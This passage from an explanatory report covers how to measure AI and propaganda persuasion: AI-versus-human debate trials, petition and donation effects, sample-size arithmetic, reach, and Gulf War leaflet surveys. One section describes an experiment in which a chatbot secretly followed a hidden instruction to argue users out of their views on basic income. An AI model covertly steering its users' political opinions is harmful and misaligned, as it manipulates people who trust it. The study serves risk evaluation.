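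This average describes an older generation of AI. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the newest model tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven of the twelve comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation. Two measured only how effective people thought the message was, which is a poor guide to its actual effect. The results also varied much more than chance would explain (*I*² = 76 percent, the estimated share of the variation that reflects real differences). The type of model, the format and the topic together appeared to account for most of this variation, but the analysis fitted five coefficients to only twelve results, so it would probably have found a pattern even if none existed.

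Political advertisements are a more demanding comparison. In their first experiment, Chen and colleagues showed some participants a 30- to 60-second video in favour of the tuition policy. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points, while conversations with AI raised it by 20.3. For the minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page, so the researchers moved those participants into the control group and used an estimate from an earlier study, adjusted for differences between the samples. That estimate was 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for AI. The tuition result is more reliable, but it still compares a short video with a conversation in which the model typically wrote more than 600 words, so the formats differed as well as the source.

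*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI and human persuaders in typed conversations. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated one of ten UK policy positions from 0 to 100, then chatted with an AI or a human without learning which. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about a neutral subject.

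| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Human effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 paid hours of research and 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
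| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers gave the humans a good chance. The debaters included four world champions, they voted on which positions to argue, and the best performers could win up to £1,000. The coaching tool let them argue with the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their conversations had shifted the other person's view, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They improved by 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant.

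No individual did reliably better than the AI's average either. The study produced 318 estimates for individual persuaders, counting debaters twice if they returned after coaching, and only three were significantly above the AI's average. About 16 would pass the same test by chance if every persuader were exactly as good as the AI.

### What happened when the AI had to slow down

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. To see how much these differences in speed and length mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made one version of the AI wait about 92 seconds before each reply and write roughly as much as the debaters did.

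The delay was easy to impose, but models are bad at writing to an exact length. The researchers corrected for this each day. If *E* is the desired average length, *p* the share of the sample already collected and *M* the average length so far, the next day's target is

(*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*).

For example, if the goal is 51 words and the first 40 percent of the sample averaged 60, the new target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words. The final average was 55.

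The slower AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the normal one and no more persuasive than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6). It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the normal one. Because the researchers assigned these limits at random, this is better evidence that volume matters than the correlations in *Levers* are. But they changed length and delay together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

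The rules of the experiment may have widened the gap in speed between the AI and the human persuaders. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and the human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker sending text messages could paste in prepared answers. People also speak much faster than they type, so the AI's lead might shrink in a phone call. In a typed chat, though, a real chatbot would be as fast as the one in the experiment, so safety testers should test it at full speed.

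### Measuring actions as well as opinions

The wartime films changed what soldiers knew but did not make them more eager to fight. Conversations with AI do affect some kinds of behaviour, at least when the action requires little of people.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which AI models tried to get UK adults, 14,779 in total, to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear war, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. To sign, participants had to go to a separate web page, enter their name and email address, accept future emails and click the button. Compared with neutral conversations, the persuasive conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, they also led people to give an average of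 8 pence more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition.

The most important result for testers is that effects on opinion poorly predicted effects on action. Across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the second, it was 0.18. These correlations alone are weak evidence because they are based on so few data points. Their 95 percent confidence intervals run from roughly −0.5 to 0.5 and from −0.6 to 0.8. The eight strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, from 16.2 to 23.7 points, which makes any correlation harder to detect.

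The results for fact-heavy instructions are more convincing. In the first experiment, these instructions had almost three times the effect of other instructions on support for the petition, but about the same effect on signing. In the second, they were again among the best for changing opinions but the worst for getting people to sign. The most effective strategy for getting signatures let the model choose from all the others, which included helping people plan when and how they would act.

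This is hard to reconcile with the analysis of 317 studies described earlier, in which attitudes were a good guide to which kind of message would change behaviour more. That analysis covers far more evidence, but probably little of it involves a model steering a conversation towards an immediate action. Until more studies measure both attitudes and behaviour, a developer worried about behaviour would do better to measure it directly than to infer it from attitudes.

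Opinions shifted mostly among participants who didn't already support the petition, while the rise in signing came mostly from those who did. Many persuasion experiments recruit only people who disagree with the model's position. That makes sense for measuring opinion change, but in this experiment it would have missed much of the effect on behaviour.

In the last experiment of their study with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Participants talked with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1).

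The AI had about three times the canvassers' effect, but participants were only deciding what to do with a small sum they had just received. The canvassers were also working through a text box, which may not be how they persuade best. Donations of this size and petition signatures are weak evidence of whether a model could persuade someone to hand over their savings or change their vote.

### Measuring again later

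Most of these numbers come from opinions measured within minutes of a conversation. When the researchers in *Levers* contacted participants again after a month, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), which tested conversations about elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, found that about a third of the effect remained after more than a month.

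The study with debaters and canvassers had the longest follow-up. In September 2026, five to ten months after the original conversations, 2,782 of the participants in the first three experiments rated the same policies again. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they donated.

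A conversation can still have a small effect months later. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects this durable are hard to explain as people telling researchers what they want to hear. That is reasonable for the 1.9 points that remained, but less so for the 11 points that disappeared, some of which could have come from participants being polite.

Missing participants can also skew a follow-up. About two-thirds of the original participants answered this one. The share was similar for those who had talked with an AI and those who had talked with a human, and the AI's lead remained after several checks for uneven dropout. The researchers had registered a plan in advance for the main experiments, but not for this analysis.

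None of these follow-ups shows what repeated conversations would do. People who use a chatbot every day might be persuaded again before the first effect fades, or they might get used to its arguments and stop listening.

### How many people an experiment needs

Before recruiting anyone, a tester should decide what size of effect the experiment needs to detect. *Statistical power* is the chance that an experiment finds a statistically significant effect if there really is one of that size. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent. With two equal groups and the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of people needed in each group is about

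*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²,

where *d* is the effect in SD. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power.

Suppose answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation (SD) of 25. An effect of 9 points, similar to that of many AI conversations, is 0.36 SD, and detecting it requires about 120 people per group. An effect of 0.85 points is 0.034 SD and requires about 13,600 per group. The second effect is roughly 11 times smaller but requires 112 times as many people, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect.

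Asking for people's opinions beforehand can reduce these numbers a lot. Most of the spread in final ratings comes from differences that existed before the conversation. If the analysis adjusts for the first rating, the required sample shrinks by a factor of

1 − *r*²,

where *r* is the correlation between the first and second ratings within a group.

| Correlation between the two ratings | People per group for 0.36 SD | People per group for 0.034 SD |
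|---|---|---|
| No first rating | 121 | 13,580 |
| 0.5 | 91 | 10,190 |
| 0.8 | 44 | 4,890 |
| 0.9 | 23 | 2,580 |

Subtracting the first rating from the second is less efficient. It multiplies the required sample by 2(1 − *r*), so the sample stays the same size at a correlation of 0.5 and grows at lower correlations. Asking for the first rating may also lead some people to stick to their answer in order to look consistent, which would make the model seem less persuasive.

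Comparisons between two persuaders need more people than comparisons with a control group, because the differences are smaller. With the same SD of 25 and no first rating, detecting the AI's 4.6-point lead over the debaters would take about 460 people per group. Detecting the 0.4-point gain from personal data in *Levers* would take more than 50,000 per group, or about 19,000 if a first rating correlated at 0.8 with the final one. Most studies of personalisation are far too small to detect a gain of that size.

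The same arithmetic matters when a developer reports that a model had "no significant effect". With 120 people per group and no first rating, the margin of error is about 6.3 points, so a measured effect of zero would be compatible with a real effect of five points. That is more than the random online workers achieved against the control group.

Follow-ups need the most planning. To detect the 1.9-point effect that remained after several months, a tester would need about 2,700 people per group to answer the second survey. If a third of participants don't return, the tester would have to recruit about 4,100 per group at the start. A first rating would help less in a follow-up than in a same-day survey, because people's opinions also change over time for unrelated reasons.

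## Counting how many people the message reaches

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers paid people to read a message or talk with a chatbot, so nearly everyone assigned to the message received it. Outside an experiment, many people never come across the message, and many others ignore it.

### From sending to acting

For a message to change behaviour, someone has to receive it, notice it, understand it, accept it and act on it. People drop out at every step, and the losses compound. Suppose a unit prints 5,000 handbills for the town's 2,000 first-time voters. The shares in this table are invented.

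| Step | Share who get past it | People left | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive | 50% | 1,000 | Ask a random sample whether they got a handbill |
| Notice | 60% | 600 | Ask what the handbill was about |
| Understand | 80% | 480 | Ask when and where the vote takes place |
| Accept | 20% | 96 | Compare opinions with those of a group that got no handbill |
| Act | 25% | 24 | Compare turnout with that of the same group |

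The 5,000 handbills produce 24 extra votes. Another 5,000 could at best reach the other half of the voters and add 24 more. If they went to the same people as before, they would add very few votes, although the number in the unit's report would double.

Measures of performance, such as the number of leaflets dropped or programmes broadcast, cover at most the first step. *FM 3-05.301* defines two closer measures, *reach*, the number of people in the audience who receive a medium at least once in a given period, and *frequency*, the number of times each of them receives it. The Army warns its analysts to count viewers rather than television sets. If 50 people share one set and 25 of them watch it regularly, the reach is 25 people, or 50 percent.

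Reach is still weak evidence about the later steps. In one of the manual's examples, truck drivers pass a billboard once a day, which gives a reach of 100 percent and a frequency of five per week even if no driver ever reads it. In the manual's sample worksheet on factory workers, AM radio reaches 99.6 percent of them, more than the 93.8 percent who own a radio, because buses and shops play it. But the analyst rates it only 4 out of 10, the lowest of the five media listed, because hardly anyone believes what they hear on it.

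Soldiers can also ask people directly whether they saw a message. The Army's sample questionnaire about safe conduct passes, which are leaflets promising safe treatment to enemy soldiers who surrender, includes the question "Have you ever seen the safe conduct pass?" Anyone who answers no skips the rest. Some people who never saw it will say yes out of politeness or confusion, so it would help to ask about an invented leaflet too. If 60 percent claim to have seen the real one and 15 percent the invented one, a better estimate of the true share is (0.60 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15), or about 53 percent.

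### Covert accounts with few readers

Social media platforms record reactions to each post, which makes it easier to see how far a campaign spreads. In 2022 Twitter and Meta removed a network of accounts that promoted pro-Western views in the Middle East and Central Asia, and gave researchers some of the data. The Twitter data covered 299,566 tweets by 146 accounts. Some accounts were openly American, while others used invented people or sham news outlets.

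According to Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Unheard Voice* (2022), the average tweet received 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets. Only 19 percent of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers. The two most-followed accounts in the Twitter data openly declared their connection to the US military. The platforms named the United States as a country of origin, and Twitter also named Great Britain, but neither said which organisation ran the covert accounts.

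Likes undercount readers, because most people who read a post don't react to it. Follower counts can overstate the audience. Several of the sham outlets' Facebook pages gained up to several thousand followers within weeks and then lost some of them, and Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory suspect that the operators had bought them. A campaign's total views can include views of posts that don't carry its message. Two of the sham outlets' videos each drew hundreds of thousands of views, but one of them was a television clip about an Uzbek farmer growing fruit in the desert, which contained no political message.

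None of this shows how the few real readers responded. But there were so few that the campaigns could hardly have affected public opinion much, however good the posts were.

### What it costs to get a conversation

In 1992, the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps, in which people first receive a message and then accept or reject it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) applied these steps to AI in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. To measure acceptance, they ran two experiments with 10,417 people and found that conversations with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet were about as persuasive as videos of human advocates. To measure how many people would receive a message, they bought advertisements inviting people to chat with a bot and counted how many did.

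The researchers combined the two steps into a cost per persuaded voter. The term is a little misleading, because a "persuaded voter" here means one additional person who supports a policy about a month later, and the researchers didn't observe any votes.

| How the message arrives | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect (points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
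| Chat, after seeing an advertisement on Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chat, after a Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chat, through the paid survey panel Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

Chatbots look cheaper here mainly because of the third column. In the first experiment, the video and the chatbot each raised support by about 5 points after a month. The researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the video's effect would remain on YouTube, where viewers are waiting to watch something else. The median answer was 14 percent, but the researchers used the lowest answer, 1 percent, and left the chatbot's effect at 100 percent.

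With the median answer, the advertisement's effect would be 0.7 points and each persuaded voter would cost about $7. If the same discount applied to both methods, even the cheapest chats would cost almost fifty times as much per persuaded voter as advertisements. The discount for chats should probably be smaller, since someone who chooses to start a conversation is likely to pay more attention than someone waiting for a video. Chen and colleagues describe their calculation as a way of setting bounds, and it can't establish which method is cheaper.

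The recruitment figures are more informative because they come from real advertisements. Of 8,253 people who saw the paid Meta advertisement, 73 (0.9 percent) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. A five-point effect on people who chat therefore averages 0.044 points across everyone who saw the advertisement. At that rate, showing it to 130 million American adults would persuade about 57,000. The Prolific panel is cheaper per person but has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign would run out of people after persuading about 5,500. Even these estimates may be too high, because people who chatted through Prolific were more willing to engage than those who came from Meta.

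Newer models change the acceptance half of the calculation. Chen and colleagues later found that conversations with models from 2025 had about one and a half times the effect of an advertisement on the tuition policy. If that advantage lasted a month, the cost of persuading someone by chatbot would fall from $48–$74 to roughly $32–$49. The share of people who respond to the invitation would stay the same. Simon also sees getting people's attention as a bottleneck, but thinks changing a view someone already holds is even harder.

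### Eight weeks with a persuasive chatbot

A company with a popular chatbot doesn't have to buy its users' attention, but it still has to bring the subject it wants to persuade them about into their conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested how well this works in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

They built a platform similar to ChatGPT and invited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2, with Claude Sonnet 5 as an option. After four weeks, in which participants got used to the platform, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

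- **The stealth group** (1,422 people) used a chatbot with a hidden instruction for eight weeks. It was to argue against the person's earlier view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions. It could do so only when the conversation offered a natural opening, briefly and at most once per conversation.
- **The control group** (1,106 people) used the same chatbot without the instruction.
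- **The single-conversation group** (632 people) also used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks. In the final survey, they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view on basic income. The other two groups chatted about autumn instead.

The researchers chose basic income because few people have firm views on it and it is easy to connect to everyday talk about work and money. Economic problems came up in 1.8 percent of conversations on the platform, compared with 0.3 percent for immigration and 0.04 percent for abortion.

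The researchers expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to come across the subject of basic income. After five weeks, only a third had. They then added an economic news story to the daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page for all three groups. By the end, 60 percent of the stealth group had seen the chatbot mention basic income at least once. The chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4 percent of their conversations.

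The stealth group's opinions moved by 0.034 SD in the intended direction, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about zero to 0.069. The single open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much. On a specific proposal of $1,500 a month, the stealth group's answers shifted by 1 percentage point, which was indistinguishable from zero, while the single-conversation group's answers shifted by 21 points.

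The "ten times" figure is imprecise because the smaller effect, that of the hidden instruction, is so uncertain. Its confidence interval runs from no effect to an effect large enough to lower the ratio to about five.

### Where the tenfold gap comes from

One obvious explanation for the gap is that many people in the stealth group never encountered an argument. We can check this with the *intention-to-treat effect*, which is the average difference between everyone assigned to a message and everyone not assigned to it, whether or not they received it. Here it is 0.034 SD. Dividing it by the difference in the share reached gives the *effect among those reached*:

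effect among those reached = intention-to-treat effect / (share reached in the assigned group − share reached in the comparison group).

Merely mentioning basic income isn't an attempt at persuasion, so the share of people reached is lower than 60 percent. Among people who answered the final survey, assignment to the stealth group made them 51 percentage points more likely to have had at least one conversation in which the AI argued for the assigned side. The effect among those reached is therefore 0.034 / 0.51, or about 0.068 SD when calculated from unrounded figures (95 percent confidence interval 0.000 to 0.136).

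This calculation assumes that the hidden instruction affected opinions only through those conversations. If the mentions that took no clear side also persuaded people, 0.068 is too high.

Limited reach therefore accounts for a factor of about two. If the chatbot had slipped a similar remark into a conversation with every participant, and they had all responded like those it did reach, the effect would still have been only about a fifth of the open conversation's. Weaker messages and later measurement must account for the remaining factor of about five.

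The stealth messages were certainly weaker. Sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a stealth conversation, compared with 212 in an open one, and the stealth remarks appeared in the middle of a conversation about something else. The researchers also measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while a stealth remark might have been weeks old by the time they measured its effect.

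A further analysis gives a rough idea of how much the delay mattered. About 24 percent of respondents had a conversation with an opening to bring up basic income within 24 hours of the final survey. Among them, the effect on those the message reached was 0.14 standard deviations.

| Group | Effect (SD) | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone assigned to the stealth chatbot | 0.034 | |
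| Those it reached | 0.068 | 2 times |
| Those it reached, with an opening in the last 24 hours | 0.14 | 2 times |
| People who had the open conversation | 0.36 | 2.6 times |

On these figures, reach, timing and the strength of the message each contribute a factor of two or a little more. The third row is the least reliable, because the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results and the group wasn't random. People who discuss money the day before a survey may differ from everyone else. Some of the open conversation's effect may also have come from participants trying to please the researchers.

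The models could persuade people. In a separate test on Prolific, one open conversation about basic income moved opinions by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 SD with Claude Sonnet 5. Hidden persuasion worked better when the person was already talking about the subject. In an earlier trial on the platform, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media and secretly instructed the chatbot either to defend it or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 SD relative to the balanced one. The difference fell to 0.10 SD after three weeks and was no longer detectable after nine.

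### Does repetition help?

Under the Army's doctrine, repetition is "essential to behavior modification." Its susceptibility ratings are partly predictions of how many exposures an audience needs. If repetition worked the same way with chatbots, weeks of small remarks might add up to a large effect.

The eight-week experiment shows no sign of this. The researchers asked everyone one question about basic income each week, and the estimated effects ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD without a clear upward trend. They also used each person's earlier conversations to predict how often the chatbot would find an opening. In the stealth group, the third with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the third with the fewest averaged 0.78, but the effect was no larger in the top third.

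That is a weak test of repetition, though. Fewer than two persuasive conversations in eight weeks is far less than the truck drivers' five billboards a week. Most participants had encountered no argument in the first five weeks, so the early surveys could hardly have detected a cumulative effect. Because the cautious hidden instruction produced so little repetition, we can't infer from this experiment what frequent repetition would do.

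More frequent arguments would also be easier to notice. Even with this restrained version, the stealth group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased (0.12 SD) and more likely to be trying to persuade them (0.13 SD) than the control group. They were also less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend (0.11 SD each). The persuasion was much more conspicuous in the open conversation, where the difference in whether the chatbot seemed to be trying to persuade was 1.55 SD.

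These users did not leave. The stealth group sent about four fewer messages per person than the others, a difference well within chance, and trusted the platform just as much. But they received $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations. Whether unpaid users would have switched to another chatbot is unknown.

### How far the result carries

Several features of the experiment probably made hidden persuasion look more effective than it would be elsewhere. The payments and the suggested economic topics created extra opportunities for persuasion, and opinions on basic income should be easier to change than opinions on abortion or a presidential candidate. People also rarely discuss elections with chatbots. Only about 0.7 percent of conversations on the platform concerned the 2026 midterm elections, even though the experiment ended about a month before them.

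Other features of the study probably made the chatbot look less effective. The researchers deliberately restrained it, and a second model removed some of its remarks about basic income if they seemed forced. They changed only the chatbot's instructions, while a company could also train a model to persuade, or could steer its web searches towards biased sources. Participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information. They had also used the platform for only four weeks when the arguments began, and a chatbot that someone has relied on for years might have more influence.

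The result is therefore good evidence about one cautious instruction on one subject, but it doesn't set an upper limit on what a determined company could do. The experiment also can't show whether either effect lasted, because the researchers cancelled the planned second survey after seeing how small the stealth effect was.

### What to report about reach

An evaluation of a chatbot in ordinary use should give enough detail for readers to repeat the calculation above:

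- **The share of people reached, and what counts as reaching them.** In this experiment, 60 percent of the stealth group saw any mention of basic income, but only 44 percent had a conversation that argued the assigned side. The second figure includes people who never answered the final survey, which is probably why it is lower than 51.
- **The share reached in the control group.** Here it was about 1 percent. If it had been 20 percent, the researchers would have had to divide by a smaller difference.
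- **The number and length of the messages each person received**, including the spread. An average of two could mean two for everybody or twenty for a tenth of the group.
- **The time between the last message and the measurement.**
- **Anything that increased reach**, such as payments or suggested topics.
- **Both effects**, on everyone assigned and among those reached. The first describes what the whole programme achieved, and the second describes the message.

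Even the best of these figures covers only the first step of the chain. The logs record that the chatbot wrote a sentence about basic income, but not whether anyone read it. At the end, testers could ask participants which subjects the chatbot had brought up and include a few false options, as with the invented leaflet. This question should come after the ones about opinions, so that it doesn't reveal the study's purpose too early.

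Researchers reporting a laboratory experiment should state that the message reached nearly every participant by design. They can then estimate how often such a conversation would occur in practice. Developers have some of the data for this estimate. Anthropic found that elections or voting came up in about 0.51 percent of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, and that users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01 percent.

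Replaying old conversations with a modified chatbot is a less reliable way to predict reach. Before the eight-week experiment, the researchers tested the final instruction on 100 real opening messages. The chatbot brought up basic income in 30 percent of the replays when arguing for it and 23 percent when arguing against it. In live use, the figure was 3.4 percent. One likely reason for the difference is that the old messages came from weeks when participants were doing paid tasks, some of which involved looking up economic data.

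## Showing that the message caused the behaviour

Even if a message reaches its whole audience and they do what the sender wanted, the message may not have made any difference. A control group shows how many people would have acted anyway, but armies in the field rarely have one, and neither do people trying to work out after an election whether AI affected the result.

### The Army's impact indicators

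Army doctrine relies instead on impact indicators, which are observed events that staff treat as signs of success or failure. The U.S. Army's 2003 manual calls an indicator positive if it points towards the objective and negative if it points away. A direct indicator is the desired behaviour itself, while an indirect one is only a sign of it. If the objective is for the target audience to vote, a 20 percent rise in turnout is positive and direct. A 5 percent fall in voter registration is negative and indirect, because registering is only a step towards voting.

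An opponent's reaction can also be an indirect indicator that a message is having an effect. If a hostile government jams a broadcast or punishes people it catches with a leaflet, that suggests it is worried, but a nervous government might jam a station that hardly anyone listens to.

The Army considers direct indicators the most reliable because, if a product calls for an action and people then take it, the product was "probably the direct cause". But it adds that soldiers must be able to show that the product motivated the action and that no other factor did. This requirement is sound, and it undercuts the presumption that the product caused the action. A count of votes measures voting better than a count of registrations does, but it is no better as evidence of why people voted.

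The Army also tells staff to check whether a campaign contributed to bad results, such as fewer enemy soldiers defecting during a large campaign to encourage defection.

### How much of a 15-point rise can the message claim?

In the manual's example of a baseline, turnout was 55 percent last year and 70 percent this year. The manual gives the increase as "15 percent", though it is 15 percentage points, or 27 percent in relative terms. The example has a baseline and a direct indicator, but no estimate of what turnout would have been without the messages.

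A similar district that held the same election but received no messages could serve as a comparison. The figures for earlier elections and for the comparison district in this table are invented.

| | District with messages | Comparison district |
|---|---|---|
| Turnout two elections ago | 53% | 50% |
| Turnout at the last election | 55% | 52% |
| Turnout at this election | 70% | 63% |
| Change since the last election | +15 points | +11 points |

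Turnout rose by 11 points where nobody received a message, perhaps because the national race was close. The estimated effect of the messages is the difference between the two changes:

(70 − 55) − (63 − 52) = 4 points.

So we can attribute about 4 of the 15 points to the messages. Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*. It assumes that turnout would have risen by the same amount in both districts without the messages, even if one district had higher turnout to begin with. Turnout rose by two points in both districts at the previous election, which makes the assumption more believable but doesn't prove it.

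Several things could still make the estimate wrong. A bitter mayoral race in only one of the districts would distort the comparison. If the unit chose its district because turnout there had been unusually low last time, some of the rise may be a return to normal. If the posters also raised turnout in the comparison district by one point, the true effect was five points instead of four. And if turnout would otherwise have grown by the same percentage in both districts, rather than by the same number of points, the messages added only 3.4 points.

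Chance is a bigger problem with only two districts. Suppose changes in turnout normally vary between districts with an SD of 4 points. The 95 percent margin of error for the difference between one district and another is then

1.96 × 4 × √2 ≈ 11 points,

so a difference of 4 points means very little. With 20 districts on each side, the margin falls to about 2.5 points. Recording turnout for thousands of voters in each of the original two districts would not help, because a local event can affect all of them at once.

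### What prisoners know

Surrender is the behaviour people most often credit to leaflets, and most of the evidence comes from prisoners. Martin Herz was the chief leaflet writer at the psychological warfare division of the Allied headquarters in Europe during the Second World War. His paper *Some Psychological Lessons From Leaflet Propaganda in World War II* (Herz, 1949) lists the signs the Allies used to judge a leaflet. They counted the leaflets prisoners carried, and asked prisoners what they remembered, what other soldiers had said about the leaflets and how they had come to surrender. They also looked at German counter-propaganda and captured reports on morale. They could observe how a unit behaved in battle after receiving a particular leaflet only "in the rarest instances".

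Prisoners can reliably say whether they understood a leaflet. For example, when the Allies learned from prisoners that German soldiers didn't recognise General Eisenhower's written signature, they printed his name in full. But a prisoner who says a leaflet influenced him has to imagine what he would have done without it. Similarly, no one could check whether some prisoners in Italy were right when they said they would have surrendered earlier if they had known how well they would be treated.

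Herz also explains that the Allies avoided blunt appeals to desert because these could put off soldiers who were only beginning to waver, while those who already wanted to desert would welcome the message anyway. The men most likely to arrive at a prison camp carrying a leaflet therefore include many whom it influenced least.

A soldier's relationships with his comrades can also affect his response to propaganda and his decision to surrender. Shils and Janowitz (1948) concluded in *Cohesion and Disintegration in the Wehrmacht in World War II* that a German soldier's relationship to his "primary group", the men he lived and fought with in his company, explained much of why he fought, why he surrendered, and why one Allied appeal worked on him when another did not. If a unit's bonds have broken down, its members may read more leaflets and also surrender more often. Comparing readers with non-readers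 would then overstate the leaflets' effect, because part of the difference in surrenders would be due to the state of the unit.

Some accounts skip the comparison. ARSOF History's *Cease Resistance*, a history of American combat propaganda, cites the "hundreds of thousands of prisoners of war who claim to have been influenced" as evidence that the propaganda worked. But an army that captures more prisoners will collect more such statements even if its leaflets have no effect.

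### Tracing the Gulf War figures

In the 1991 Gulf War, an American-led coalition dropped about 29 million leaflets on Iraqi forces in Kuwait and southern Iraq. The most quoted evidence of their effect is a survey of some 250 Iraqi prisoners. Hosmer's RAND study for the US Air Force, *Psychological Effects of U.S. Air Operations in Four Wars* (1996), traces the survey's results to a prisoner-of-war report of 14 March 1991, which the intelligence staff of the US Army's VII Corps cited a year later.

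| | Leaflets | Radio | Loudspeakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received the messages | 98% | 58% | 34% |
| Believed them | 88% | 46% | 18% |
| Said the messages influenced their surrender or desertion | 70% | 34% | 16% |

More than four times as many prisoners said they were influenced by leaflets as by loudspeakers, but much of this gap arose because leaflets reached more prisoners. Among the prisoners each medium reached, 71 percent said leaflets influenced them, compared with 59 percent for radio and 47 percent for loudspeakers. These percentages assume that prisoners only reported being influenced by media that had reached them.

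Hosmer warns that the prisoners didn't represent the whole Iraqi army. Most came from front-line infantry divisions, which received the most leaflets and had the least chance to retreat. People who cite the numbers don't always include this warning. Psywarrior's hobbyist page *Gulf War Facts on the Effectiveness of PSYOP* describes the leaflets as "reaching approximately 98% of the 300,000 troops". That would be about 294,000 soldiers, but the survey only shows that leaflets reached about 245 prisoners.

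Claims about the effect of the leaflets grew in the same way. Colonel Jeffrey Jones, who commanded a PSYOP battalion in the war, wrote in *PSYOP in Desert Shield Storm and Urban Freedom* (1994) that the messages persuaded about 44 percent of the Iraqi army to desert and more than 87,000 soldiers to surrender. But 87,000 is also the total number of surrenders in an account by The Independent, so Jones seems to credit PSYOP with all of them. The survey doesn't support that, because even if the prisoners were representative and all right about their own motives, leaflets influenced 70 percent of surrenders, or about 61,000. "Influenced" is also much weaker than "persuaded", since a soldier could have decided to give up and then used the leaflet to learn how to do it safely. Hosmer reports that in many cases the appeals helped trigger the surrender of men who were already thinking of leaving.

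Others attributed the desertions to bombing. The Los Angeles Times article *Bombing Caused 200,000 Iraqi Troops to Desert, U.S. Estimates* (1991) quotes the Air Force chief of staff, Merrill McPeak, who said Iraqi prisoners had described being terrorised and demoralised by the air attacks. Prisoners' statements therefore served as evidence for both explanations, leaflets and bombing.

Both claims could be partly right, because the coalition used leaflets and bombs together. Leaflets warned the soldiers of six Iraqi divisions that B-52s would bomb them the next day. After the raid, more leaflets reminded them that the warning had been true. A history by the U.S. Air Force concludes that air strikes made the leaflets' later threats more believable. When two causes strengthen each other, there may be no single correct way to divide the credit. Here are some invented surrender rates:

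| | No leaflets | Leaflets |
|---|---|---|
| No bombing | 2% | 5% |
| Bombing | 20% | 35% |

Leaflets add 3 points without bombing and 15 points with it. Bombing adds 18 points without leaflets and 30 with them. If the PSYOP unit claims its 15 points and the air force claims its 30, together they claim 45 points of a 33-point rise. Reporting the whole table is more informative, but that requires some units that received only leaflets and some that received only bombs.

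The coalition also tried a "surrender hotline", broadcasting a radio frequency on which Iraqi commanders could offer to give up. It drew only a few "nibbles". According to a U.S. Special Operations Command account quoted by Hosmer, the true aim was to make Iraqi officers distrust their communications, and any surrenders would have been a side benefit. That may be accurate, but an assessor should insist that planners write down the aim in advance, because they can call almost any campaign a success if they can choose its aim afterwards.

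### How a useless leaflet could reach 98 percent of prisoners

We can't infer anything about the leaflets' effect from the 98 percent figure unless we also know how many of the soldiers who did not surrender had seen one. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 soldiers surrendered, and 1,960 of those 2,000 had seen a leaflet. This table shows how the conclusion depends on how many of the other 8,000 had seen one.

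| Share of the other 8,000 who saw a leaflet | Surrender rate among those who saw one | Surrender rate among those who didn't |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 1% |
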